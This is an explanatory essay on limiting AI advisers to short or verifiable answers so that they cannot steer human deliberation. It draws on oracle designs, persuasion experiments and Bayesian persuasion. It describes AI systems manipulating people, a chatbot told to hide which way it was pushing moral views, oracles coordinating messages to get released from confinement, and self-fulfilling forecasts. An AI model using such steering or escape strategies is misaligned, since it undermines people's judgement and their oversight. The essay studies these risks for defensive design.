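# Restricting AI Advisers to Short or Checkable Answers to Limit Persuasion

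## Why anyone would limit what an AI adviser may say

A restricted adviser is an AI system that may give only certain kinds of output, such as a yes or no, a number, a fact, a citation or a proof. An open-ended adviser may argue, explain and converse at any length, as ordinary chatbots do. People who propose restriction mostly have in mind groups of humans who deliberate about what they value with help from very capable AI systems. They fear that a system free to argue would end up deciding the question for the group.

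### The long reflection

The most ambitious version of such a deliberation is the long reflection, a hypothetical period in which humanity works out what is of value before it makes irreversible choices. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue for it. *Long reflection*, a wiki entry from the effective altruism community (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), describes their position. They think that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, it should not immediately arrange the universe's resources according to its present values. Ord named the period in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, gives an attempt to spread to the stars as its example of an irreversible choice.

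The case for waiting rests on the chance of moral error. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with MacAskill, summarises it as the danger that locking in today's best guesses would also lock in mistakes nobody can see yet. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* asks whether humanity could ever reach such a period of reflection. The problem of advice arises either way, because any body that makes a hard-to-reverse decision about values faces it on a smaller scale.

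AI advisers come into discussions of the long reflection largely because of how long people expect it to take. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought (2026), has the impression that thinkers in the field now take seriously a reflection of weeks or months. They reason that AI may fit a hundred years of intellectual progress into ten, and that reflection would speed up too. Torges thinks this conflates learning with becoming. Learning means coming to more accurate beliefs where there is a fact of the matter, and AI could speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what one values, which takes engagement and practice on the timescale of a human life. An AI system that takes part in becoming acts less like a scientist and more like a mentor or a friend,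 and people would have to learn to tell whether its influence serves or undermines them.

Some writers would go further and hand decisions over to AI. A guest post at Forethought argues that a decision-making system should be judged by the quality of its decisions, and that the harm of disenfranchising humans is small compared with the stakes. Torges replies that somebody would still have to decide which AI system to hand off to. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, keeps humans in charge and hopes that trusted advisers with shared methods for finding truth would help whole populations coordinate. Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt, including that advisers might supply "convincing but not wise arguments" and that nobody may be able to validate their advice. Restricting the adviser is one response to those doubts, because it leaves both the arguing and the decision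 to humans.

### An assembly with a century-long question

In an imaginary case, a national assembly of 200 members must decide whether to spend 1% of national income each year on a project whose benefits would come a century from now.

The members disagree about how to vote partly because nobody is sure how well the project will work, or how rich people in the next century will be without it. But several would still disagree if they knew. One holds that a poor family today has a stronger claim on the money than a family that does not exist yet. Another thinks a life counts the same whenever it is lived. A third likes the project but objects to committing future parliaments to it.

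They might ask their AI adviser how likely the project is to work, how large the benefit is for each unit of cost, what philosophers have written about duties to future people, or whether there is a consideration that everyone in the room has missed. They might also ask whether they should do the project. An answer to that last question without reasons is a bare verdict.

### Good reasons and effective ones

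Suppose the adviser can give open-ended answers, and after a week of conversations support for the project rises from 80 members to 130. The fifty new supporters may have learned something, or the adviser may have found the words that work on each of them. The vote is the same either way, and being convinced may feel much the same too.

The central worry behind restriction is that if an adviser argues better than any human, a body's values could change without anyone, inside or outside it, being able to tell good reasons from effective ones. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed article in *Philosophy & Technology*, describes the damage as undercutting defeat, a philosopher's term for evidence that breaks the link between a reason and a conclusion without counting against the conclusion. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks red, then learns that red lamps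 are lighting it, loses their reason to think the wall is red, though it may well be. The article argues that, in the same way, once highly persuasive AI-written arguments are common, people lose warrant for beliefs they formed through argument. They lose it even for beliefs that rest on good arguments, so the problem affects honest advisers too.

Training can produce such a system without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer wants a model to be good at moral philosophy, so it asks professional philosophers to grade the model's arguments and trains the model on the grades. The model gets better at earning high grades, which is the same as being right only as far as the philosophers can recognise what is right. A flood eventually exposes a bad flood forecast, but nothing comparable may ever expose a mistaken view in ethics, such as one about what the present owes the future. Forethought's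 *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists false but memetically powerful ideas, meaning ideas that spread well whatever their merit, among the things that could block moral convergence.

Persuasion, in the ordinary sense, changes a person's mind by offering considerations they can inspect and weigh. Manipulation works around the person's judgement, for instance by exploiting fatigue or fear, and usually fails once the target sees how it works. Steering moves a decision toward what the adviser or its maker wants, by honest or dishonest means. An adviser manipulates if it frightens a tired assembly member with a story about drowned grandchildren. It steers if it tells the assembly only true things but picks those that favour a project because its maker would build the project. Philosophers could dispute whether such selection is also manipulation.

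Steering is the most useful of the three notions for someone designing or judging an adviser, because an evaluator can measure it without first deciding where persuasion becomes manipulation. The evaluator varies the adviser's goal and measures how closely decisions follow it.

### Will AI become extremely persuasive?

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* claims that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within the lifetimes of people alive today, and that such systems may well not be reliably truthful. There is already some evidence that AI can be persuasive without being truthful. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that language models have potent abilities to promote both truth and falsehood. *Believe Me*, a newsletter post, describes experiments in which AI systems beat elite debaters and professional fundraisers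 unless researchers limited the systems' responses to human length and speed.

Some sceptics doubt that AI will be dangerously persuasive. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." *Sophistry on steroids?* reads recent research as showing that AI is about as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and calls some of the worries overblown. Its main concern is that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the stock of arguments that everyone else draws on.

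A more interesting sceptical argument is that AI advisers will cause the same kind of trouble as today's technical advisers, which democracies have survived. Defence experts and economists often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and some have political biases. Politicians trust them too much or too little. These advisers have real influence, but they are not irresistible. The argument may no longer hold once decision makers cannot follow the issues, even with help from rival advisers, and have to defer to AI advisers completely.

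The comparison with a human expert is limited, because an AI system may do more than give advice. It may also summarise the documents, filter the correspondence and draft the replies. It may do so for all 200 members at once, in which case a member who asks a colleague for a second opinion gets the same system's opinion again. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the system will be in people's interest, because it is so often useful, and that the question will be whether they notice when something is off. It rejects the usual picture of a salesman persuading a customer.

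*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* places persuasion on a spectrum. At one end, a system gradually builds trust, reports selectively, and later uses that trust. At the other, a sudden input does to judgement roughly what an optical illusion does to sight. Caplan's doubt about the sudden kind is reasonable, but it gives no reason to doubt the gradual kind.

Both sides expect people to defer heavily to a very competent adviser, but they disagree about how soon this will happen and whether "persuasion" is the right name for it. The second disagreement matters for restriction. Limiting the adviser to short answers would remove much of the danger if it comes from eloquence, but perhaps little if it comes from a long record of being right, because a bare "yes" from the same adviser could then move the assembly nearly as far as an essay.

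### Five minutes with a chatbot

Values might resist influence of this sort better than factual beliefs do. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from April 2026, reports a small test of whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. The analysis covered 53 volunteers recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Each volunteer read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the cases, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. The volunteers then rated each case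 again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot's instructions were to present itself as a neutral coach and to use questions and comparisons. It was supposed to raise a rating by bringing up things like foreseeable harm, lower one by bringing up things like situational pressure, and never reveal which way it was pushing. The instructions did not require it to say anything false.

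| Average immorality rating (1 to 9) | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were statistically significant immediately after the conversation and two weeks later. The averages moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction over those two weeks, but this further change was not significant for either shift. It is therefore safer to say that the effect lasted than to say, as the abstract does, that it grew.

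The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, except for ratings of exactly 5, where it chose a direction at random. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway when people answer the same question twice. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by splitting the neutral-chat cases by starting score. Those ratings had not moved significantly right after the chat, which supports the immediate effect. But by two weeks, the neutral-chat ratings that started above 5 had fallen too, so some of the lasting lenient shift may be ordinary drift. The neutral chats also never discussed the moral case, so five minutes of even-handed thought about the manager and his relative might have moderated people's ratings without any steering.

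Participants' judgements about punishment barely moved toward the chatbot's. The claim that they remained unaware of the attempt to influence them rests on indirect evidence, namely that they rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. And since hardly anyone was pushed away from the middle, the assembly cannot learn from this experiment whether an adviser could make a moderate person's views extreme. The experiment does make it harder to assume that moral judgements are too deeply held for a short conversation to change.

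### Sending less, or sending only what others can check

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* lists two kinds of limit. One caps the amount of contact, for example at less than one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour. The other restricts output to mathematical proofs, code and scientific text, which others can verify.

The amount of information an adviser sends can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two possible messages, such as a "yes" from an adviser that could only have answered yes or no. A choice among eight options carries three bits, because three successive two-way choices pick out one of eight. A choice among *N* messages carries at most log₂(*N*) bits, and less on average when the listener can largely guess the answer beforehand. A whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 is a choice among 101 messages, or about 6.7 bits.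 A reply of 1,000 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, could carry up to about 4,755 bits, though real prose carries far fewer because most strings of letters are gibberish.

An adviser's bandwidth is how much it can say in total over a whole deliberation. Capping the rate of messages limits bandwidth only loosely if each message can run to pages. Designs for oracles, AI systems that can act on the world only by answering questions, can limit it much more tightly by fixing a short list of possible answers in advance. Low bandwidth leaves the adviser little room to tell stories, answer objections or tailor an appeal to one member's fears, but it doesn't make the answer any more likely to be true.

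A checkable output is one whose correctness someone can establish without trusting the adviser. Such an output can be long. For example, the assembly might ask whether any rule for weighing present against future lives can satisfy five conditions that its members all find attractive, and the adviser might return a proof that none can. The proof might run to 300,000 characters, or at most about 1.4 million bits by the same count. If the adviser writes it in a formal language, a proof-checking program can confirm every step, and the members need to trust only the program and the way the question was put. A bare "yes" to "should we fund the project?" is short, but no member can check it. Some outputs are both short and checkable, such as a cost total that the assembly's own clerks can recompute in an afternoon.

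An answer that turns out to be correct can still hide a good deal of steering. In the Forethought essay, Torges considers an AI system that predicts what a person will choose, and notes that several different predictions might each come true once the person hears them. Suppose the assembly is so evenly divided, and respects its adviser so much, that "you will approve" would lead it to approve and "you will reject" would lead it to reject. The adviser could then determine the vote with a one-bit answer, and its prediction would be correct whichever one it gave.

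## Choosing the permitted answers and counting the bits

The designers of a restricted adviser have to specify exactly what it may output. The strictest proposals come from work on oracles. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and a less restricted one that can give a probability to three significant figures. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) let humans write any short list of allowed answers in advance. They also consider allowing free text, as long as each message is shorter than the shortest one that could do harm, though someone would have to estimate that length.

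Other proposals restrict the channel and leave the content fairly open. The list of safeguards that would cap the rate of messages, or permit only proofs, code and scientific text, also calls for testers to start with written text, then add images, audio and video in that order. It calls for a weaker model to reword the strong model's writing before a human reads it. The weaker model can also paraphrase what humans type, so that the strong model learns less about who they are.

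That list rests on several stated assumptions. One is that neither people nor automated systems can easily detect manipulation, which its author thinks is only 45% likely. Another is that persuasion has to be gradual. A third is that persuasion isn't infectious, meaning that someone won over by the adviser does not become an equally powerful persuader. This last assumption may well be true, but it is less reassuring for an assembly than for a laboratory, because members argue with each other all day, and one who hears a good line from the adviser can repeat it to the other 199 without any special talent.

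### Twenty questions

Suppose the assembly allows itself 20 yes-or-no questions and hears the answers in public. The adviser can then produce 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different transcripts, so its bandwidth is 20 bits. Members can choose each question based on earlier answers without changing the count, because each answer is still either yes or no.

Small additions to the permitted answers quickly raise the number of possible replies. A sensible designer would let a yes-or-no adviser decline a question it can't answer, but a refusal is a third possible reply. If the adviser may also answer with a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, it has 104 possible replies to every question.

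| What the adviser may send | Possible transcripts | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 public answers, yes or no | 2²⁰, about 1 million | 20 |
| 20 public answers, yes, no or refusal | 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion | 32 |
| 20 public answers, yes, no, refusal or a percentage | 104²⁰ | 134 |
| 20 private yes-or-no answers to each of the 200 members | 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 4,000 |

Timing also adds bits if the adviser controls it. An answer that can arrive in any of 60 seconds carries up to 5.9 extra bits. The designer can remove most of these extra bits by fixing one format for each question and releasing every answer at a set time. Refusals are harder to remove, since an adviser that must always say yes or no will sometimes have to guess.

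The bits in a sentence are harder to count. In the mid-20th century, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated that each character of printed English carries about 1 bit, against the 4.8 bits that 27 equally likely symbols could carry. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models give similar values. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competing against elite debaters averaged 294 words a message, or 55 when the researchers held them to human length and pace. At six characters a word, counting the space, the longer message carries roughly 1,760 bits. The shorter one carries roughly 330, about 16 times as many as all 20 of the assembly's public answers.

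The figure of 1 bit is an average that depends on context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text slowly becomes more predictable as a model is given more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. A page deep inside a long report therefore carries slightly fewer bits than the same page on its own.

More seriously, an adviser trying to pack in information can use odd words and spellings instead of average prose. If it may use only lower-case letters and spaces, a 55-word message can carry at most 4.8 bits a character, or nearly 1,600 bits in total, and a designer who wants a guarantee has to use that maximum. Having a weaker model reword the message helps because it removes much of the strong model's choice of wording, although the strong model still chooses what to mention.

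Bit counts also explain the caution about voice. The safeguards' author is not worried about ten words drawn from the 20,000 most common in English, which carry at most 143 bits, but is less confident about five seconds of unrestricted audio. A speaker could also say about ten words in that time, and the sound would take up 320,000 bits even at telephone quality. Much of that is noise that no listener would notice, but some of it is tone, hesitation and warmth.

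A bit count caps how many different things an adviser can say, and leaves open how far any one of them moves a vote.

### An oracle that picks from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is the most carefully specified design of this kind. They assume a worst-case system that is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward. They also assume that at least one possible output would get it released from confinement, earning it the largest reward available. If its outputs were unrestricted, it would choose such an output.

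So humans write a list, *L*, of allowed answers, and leave out anything that might lead to release. The oracle picks one answer, *o*, from *L*. Humans read it and act on it, and events take their course. The oracle then receives a reward, *R*(*o*), that depends on its answer and on what happened, and the episode is over. For instance, *L* might be 32 companies, and the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

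*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. Picking the best company earns 1, picking the worst earns 0, and the rest fall evenly in between.

The reward has to end with the episode. If the oracle could collect rewards over many questions, it might give up some reward on the early ones to split a harmful message across several answers that are each harmless on their own.

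Splitting a question between two oracles can also produce a longer message than humans have judged safe. Suppose they are confident that no 5-bit message can hurt them, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. They would have approved the 32 options for each half, but not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combined messages, one of which might get both oracles released.

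The danger depends on when the humans can score the answers. If they can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second, the first oracle gains nothing by contributing to a harmful message. But if they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles gain by completing such a message. The assembly's 20 questions are therefore safest when somebody can check each answer before asking the next question. "Is the engineers' cost estimate too low?" might qualify if auditors can settle it within the month.

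The assembly also can't be sure that its oracle is the only one. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) that building one such system is evidence that others could exist. If a newspaper runs its own oracle and prints the answers, members will combine them with their own adviser's answers, regardless of the assembly's rules.

The question that the assembly cares about most fits this design badly. It will take a century to find out whether the project was worth the money, and the episode can't stay open that long, so someone has to score the answer early. For questions whose answers nobody can look up, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that humans fund the research project the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. *Contest*, a 2019 forum post that offered $1,000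 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle, describes the same scheme with a verdict after one year. The assembly could run pilot projects this way, but the oracle would then be rewarded for picking whatever will look best to the judges after a year, which may be useless to people a century later.

It is also uncertain whether anyone can build a system that optimizes only for the current episode. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the two designs, a reader objected that relying on this assumes the AI will behave well. The reply was that the designers give the oracle its reward, so they can define it to be episodic. That is true of the reward, but a system trained with an episodic reward might still pursue something else.

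### An oracle that earns nothing when people read it

The counterfactual oracle takes a different route, and its answers can be long. The assembly asks it for a number, *F*, that will become known later, such as next year's spending on the project. The oracle gives its estimate, *o*. Then a random device decides, with some small probability, whether an erasure event, *E*, happens. If it does, no human ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits until *F* is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do the members read what it said. In symbols,

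*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its highest expected score by reporting what it really expects. Minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is a simple example. If *m* is the value that the oracle expects on average, its expected score is

−(variance of *F*) − (*m* − *o*)².

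The oracle's answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when *o* = *m*. If *F* is 1 when a pilot succeeds and 0 when it fails, and the oracle believes success is 70% likely, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.21. Reporting 0.9 to please the project's supporters lowers the expected score to −0.25, as does reporting a cautious 0.5.

All this depends on the forecast having no effect on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds this assumption stated as early as 1956 and notes that most later work also makes it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show what can happen without it. They imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use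 the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula for how readers react, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that the true probability. Any of these would be an honest answer, but none earns the best score under the squared-error rule. Announcing that a run is certain makes one 94.6% likely, giving an expected squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest 10% or 90%. A forecaster that maximised its score would therefore exaggerate and bring about a run that an honest 10% would probably have avoided.

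Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. Strictly proper rules make honesty the only best policy when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule rewards dishonesty in some cases where it does. If the effect is limited and there are only two outcomes, they can design rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty. This is impossible with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also constructs rules for two outcomes that remove the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

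The erasure event deals with the problem more directly. The oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure times its expected score when an erasure happens. That probability is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The best answer is the oracle's expectation of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't influence *F*, so the oracle can't increase its reward through manipulation.

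The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made its underlying profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of its underlying profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. So if a company's underlying profit was 6 and people read a prediction of 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the cases where nobody read the prediction, but not in the cases where people did, which are the only ones where it is useful to them.

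The design also requires users to specify the question precisely enough for a machine to score the answer, and the oracle must not be able to fool that machine. After an erasure, users must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer would then be a prediction about people who had read the second one's. A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle could assume that all later answers will also go unread. The reply was that the oracle would then describe a very unlikely world full of frustrated people. If erasures happen once in 100 questions, three in a row happen once in a million, and an assembly that had just had three answers withheld might not behave normally.

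### "What will we conclude after reflection?"

Members might want to ask their adviser what they would think of the project after two years of careful reflection, instead of spending two years reflecting on it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke have a test for whether a question suits a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read. They call a question top answer preserving if the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best when it speaks. Suppose 150 members would approve the project if they heard no prediction, and a prediction can sway at most 20 votes. "You will approve" is correct either way, even though hearing it may change the tally. But if only 105 members would approve, the oracle can say "you will reject", and 20 members can make that true by switching their votes. To tell which case it was in, the assembly would need to know how much its members defer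 to the adviser.

A question about the assembly's own conclusions is likely to fail the test, since the outcome is entirely what the members come to think. The evenly divided assembly that trusts its adviser would again make either prediction, approval or rejection, come true. If an assembly resents its adviser, enough members may vote to prove it wrong that neither prediction would be correct.

Allowing a probability instead of a verdict solves the second problem. If the chance of approval changes smoothly with the number the adviser announces, at least one number stays true after people hear it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this result to economists in 1954. For example, a contrarian assembly might be 80% likely to approve after hearing "0%" and 20% likely after hearing "100%", with the likelihood falling in a straight line in between.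 "50%" would then be correct. But this increases the adviser's answer from 1 bit to 6.7 bits, and in other assemblies the adviser may have several correct numbers to choose from.

Heitzig thinks the real danger is the choice among self-fulfilling answers. People consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer, so influence itself isn't a fault. But when forecasts of 10% and 90% would each come true if given, any method of picking one gives a capable system something to exploit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a predictor without goals called Scientist AI, accepts that even an honest predictor can change the outcome it predicts. According to Heitzig, the Scientist AI programme currently leaves the choice among self-fulfilling answers to audited human judgement.

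Heitzig's alternative is to report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases, the set is an interval. It runs from the event's probability if the oracle gives no answer to the value the answers would settle at if people kept hearing an answer and asking again. Suppose the assembly would approve with probability 40% if it heard nothing. Hearing "40%" raises that to 46%, hearing "46%" raises it to about 50%, and the numbers eventually settle at 55%. The oracle would report "between 40% and 55%". If it applies the rule faithfully, it has no choice about what to report. But the rule depends on the oracle's own estimates of how members would react to answers it never gives, and the assembly cannot check most of those estimates.

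A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by predicting what the assembly would conclude if it did not read the prediction. Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions in general, arguing that once someone reads the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false, so the answer doesn't describe the actual situation. This is a serious objection if an entrepreneur wants to know whether her company will succeed. It is weaker for the assembly, because its members want to know roughly what they would conclude without the adviser's influence.

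To get an honest answer, though, the assembly has to finish its reflection in the erased cases. It might commit in advance that, one time in 100, the prediction will stay sealed and the members will deliberate for the full two years and then vote, so that the prediction can be scored against the result. If the oracle predicts that they will lose patience in those cases and toss a coin, its best answer is a prediction of the coin toss rather than of what they would decide after deliberating. If the reflection has no agreed end, as the long reflection may not, the oracle's prediction can never be scored.

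Training is also a problem. The network that predicted company profits learned only from erased episodes, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's graph of its progress marks every 500 episodes. No assembly will complete 500 two-year reflections. Entries in the *Contest* discussion include less demanding versions. In one, the oracle predicts what a committee of humans would recommend doing next. In another, it predicts the message its user would most want to send back after a week without the answer. A dozen members could hold week-long deliberations often enough to produce a steady supply of erased cases, but the assembly would learn only what a dozen people think after a week and would still have to guess whether two years would have changed their minds.

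Commenters on *Contest* pointed out that when an oracle predicts what humans will write, its prediction includes the effects of whatever influenced them in the world where its answer goes unread. If a hostile AI system came to power during that week and wrote the message itself, an accurate oracle would pass on that system's message. The assembly faces a milder version of this problem. Its members would presumably keep talking to ordinary chatbots during an erased reflection, and if those chatbots steered them, an accurate prediction of their conclusion would include the effects of that steering.

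## How far a few bits can steer a decision

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced a model of how far a message can move the decision of a perfectly rational listener who knows that the speaker wants something. A sender commits to a rule for what to report in each possible state of the world. A receiver who knows the rule hears the report, updates her beliefs by the laws of probability, and does whatever she then thinks best. The sender can't depart from the rule, can't pay the receiver, and gains nothing from eloquence. The model suits restricted advisers because it isolates the influence an adviser still has when it can send only information.

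### A prosecutor who reports honestly

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

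If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones then get a "guilty" report, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge hears "guilty", the probability of guilt is

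0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge has made no mistake, but only the prosecutor has benefited from the investigation. The judge would be right in 70 cases out of 100 if she acquitted everyone. She is also right in 70 when she follows the reports, because she convicts all 30 guilty people and acquits 40 of the 70 innocent ones.

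His report of "innocent" leaves the judge certain, while "guilty" leaves her exactly undecided between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this pattern holds apart from some special cases. So if an adviser is known to favour a project and follows the reporting rule that suits it best, its "no" is very strong evidence and its "yes" is only just strong enough to win approval.

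### One bit for one vote

Suppose the assembly's members think the century-long project has a 30% chance of working, and would approve it at 50% or higher. The adviser's maker wants to build it. The assembly lets the adviser give only a single "yes" or "no" to the question "Will the project work?" If the adviser says "yes" whenever the project would work, and three times in seven when it wouldn't, the chance of approval rises from zero to 60%. The answer can carry one bit, but on average it reduces the members' uncertainty by only 0.28 bits.

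On a yes-or-no decision, an adviser limited to one bit can be as persuasive as one allowed a thousand pages. Suppose it could send any of a million different reports. Each report would lead the assembly either to approve or to reject, so we could sort them into two piles and replace every report with the name of its pile. Members who would have approved after any report in the first pile will still approve when they learn only that the report came from that pile. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions.

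The proof applies to rational listeners. Experiments are needed to measure how much the persuasion of real people depends on stories, which a one-bit answer can't convey. Keeping answers short does not by itself protect against persuasion that works through information.

### Who sets the question and the bar

The prosecutor's power comes from choosing the investigation, and an adviser that chooses the question has the same power, even if it never says anything false. Suppose the assembly's members believe a project has a 30% chance of working, and the pass mark for its pilot is so low that every project that would work passes, along with three in seven of those that wouldn't. If the adviser can get the assembly to ask "Did the pilot pass?", it can answer truthfully every time and still win approval 60% of the time. If the members set the mark themselves, so that every project that would work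 still passes but only one in 20 of the others does, a "yes" raises their belief to about 90%, and the chance of approval falls to 33.5%.

The assembly should also decide, before it asks the adviser, how sure it needs to be to approve. If members start with a belief *p* and approve only at some higher threshold *t*, the adviser can win approval with probability at most *p*/*t*. With a starting belief of 30%, that limit is 60% for a threshold of 50%, and 33% for a threshold of 90%. To reach the 33%, the adviser has to cut its false "yes" answers from three in seven of the cases where the right answer is no to one in 21. Members would then decide correctly about 97% of the time instead of 70%. The higher threshold therefore helps even members who mind both kinds of mistake equally and would have been content with 50%, because it forces the adviser to supply better information.

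This works only if the adviser expects the assembly to keep to its threshold. If members are likely to approve the project once it looks more likely than not to succeed, the adviser can go back to giving three false answers in seven. The threshold can also be too high. Perhaps nobody can be more than 80% sure how a project will turn out over a century, in which case an assembly with a 90% threshold would reject every project, including the good ones.

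### Many decisions through a narrow channel

A one-bit limit does restrict steering when a decision has more than two options or when there are several decisions to make. If the assembly is choosing among five budgets, a one-bit answer can recommend either of two but none of the other three. If it has ten votes to take, one bit can't carry a separate recommendation for each.

Even so, a persuader may lose a much smaller share of its influence than of its bandwidth. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) describes a firm with many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Its investors approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure that it is good. With a one-bit message for each project, the firm can get 4/7 (about 57%) of them approved.

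Then the investors halve the number of messages. If the firm used them all on half its projects, it would get 2/7 (29%) of its projects approved. It does better by pairing projects and sending one message for each pair. It always sends "good" if both projects are good, does so one time in six if only one is, and never does if both are bad. After a "good" message, each project in the pair has a 7/8 chance of being good, so the investors approve both, and the firm gets a third of its projects approved. By using larger and larger groups, it can get close to 51.9%, which is only about a tenth fewer approvals than before the cut.

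The firm loses so little because even its best unrestricted scheme conveys only about 0.69 bits about each project. A limit of half a bit therefore makes it convey only slightly less. A cap on bits would have more effect if the assembly tied each answer to one named question and refused verdicts on packages.

### A list of *k* answers

In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (revised June 2026), Aybas and Turkel work out what a persuader can achieve with only *k* messages. They extend a graph that Kamenica and Gentzkow use for the prosecutor, which plots the chance that the judge convicts against her belief that the defendant is guilty.

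```
1.0 |                   o====================
0.8 |               .
0.6 |           X
0.4 |       .
0.2 |   .
0.0 o===================
    0          0.3     0.5                  1
```

The double lines show what the judge does at each belief. She convicts if her belief is 0.5 or higher and acquits otherwise. The dots show the chances of conviction the prosecutor can achieve by mixing a report that takes her belief to 0 with one that takes it to 0.5. Her beliefs after the reports must average to her starting belief of 0.3, so he ends up at X, a 60% chance of conviction. Drawing the highest outline that such mixtures can reach is called concavification.

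With three possible states of the world, beliefs fill a triangle instead of a line, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. Aybas and Turkel's *k*-concavification finds the best *k* points in the triangle whose weighted average is the starting belief. Three points can surround the starting belief instead of lying on a straight line through it, as two must.

Suppose exactly one of three designs for the project will work: A with probability 1/2, or B or C with probability 1/4 each. The adviser may send one of two messages, and its maker earns the same profit whichever design the assembly funds.

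| How sure the assembly must be to fund a design | The adviser's best use of two messages | Chance that some design gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | "A" two-thirds of the time, "B" one-third; each is right 75% of the time | 100% |
| 80% | "A" five-eighths of the time, right 80% of the time; otherwise "none" | 62.5% |

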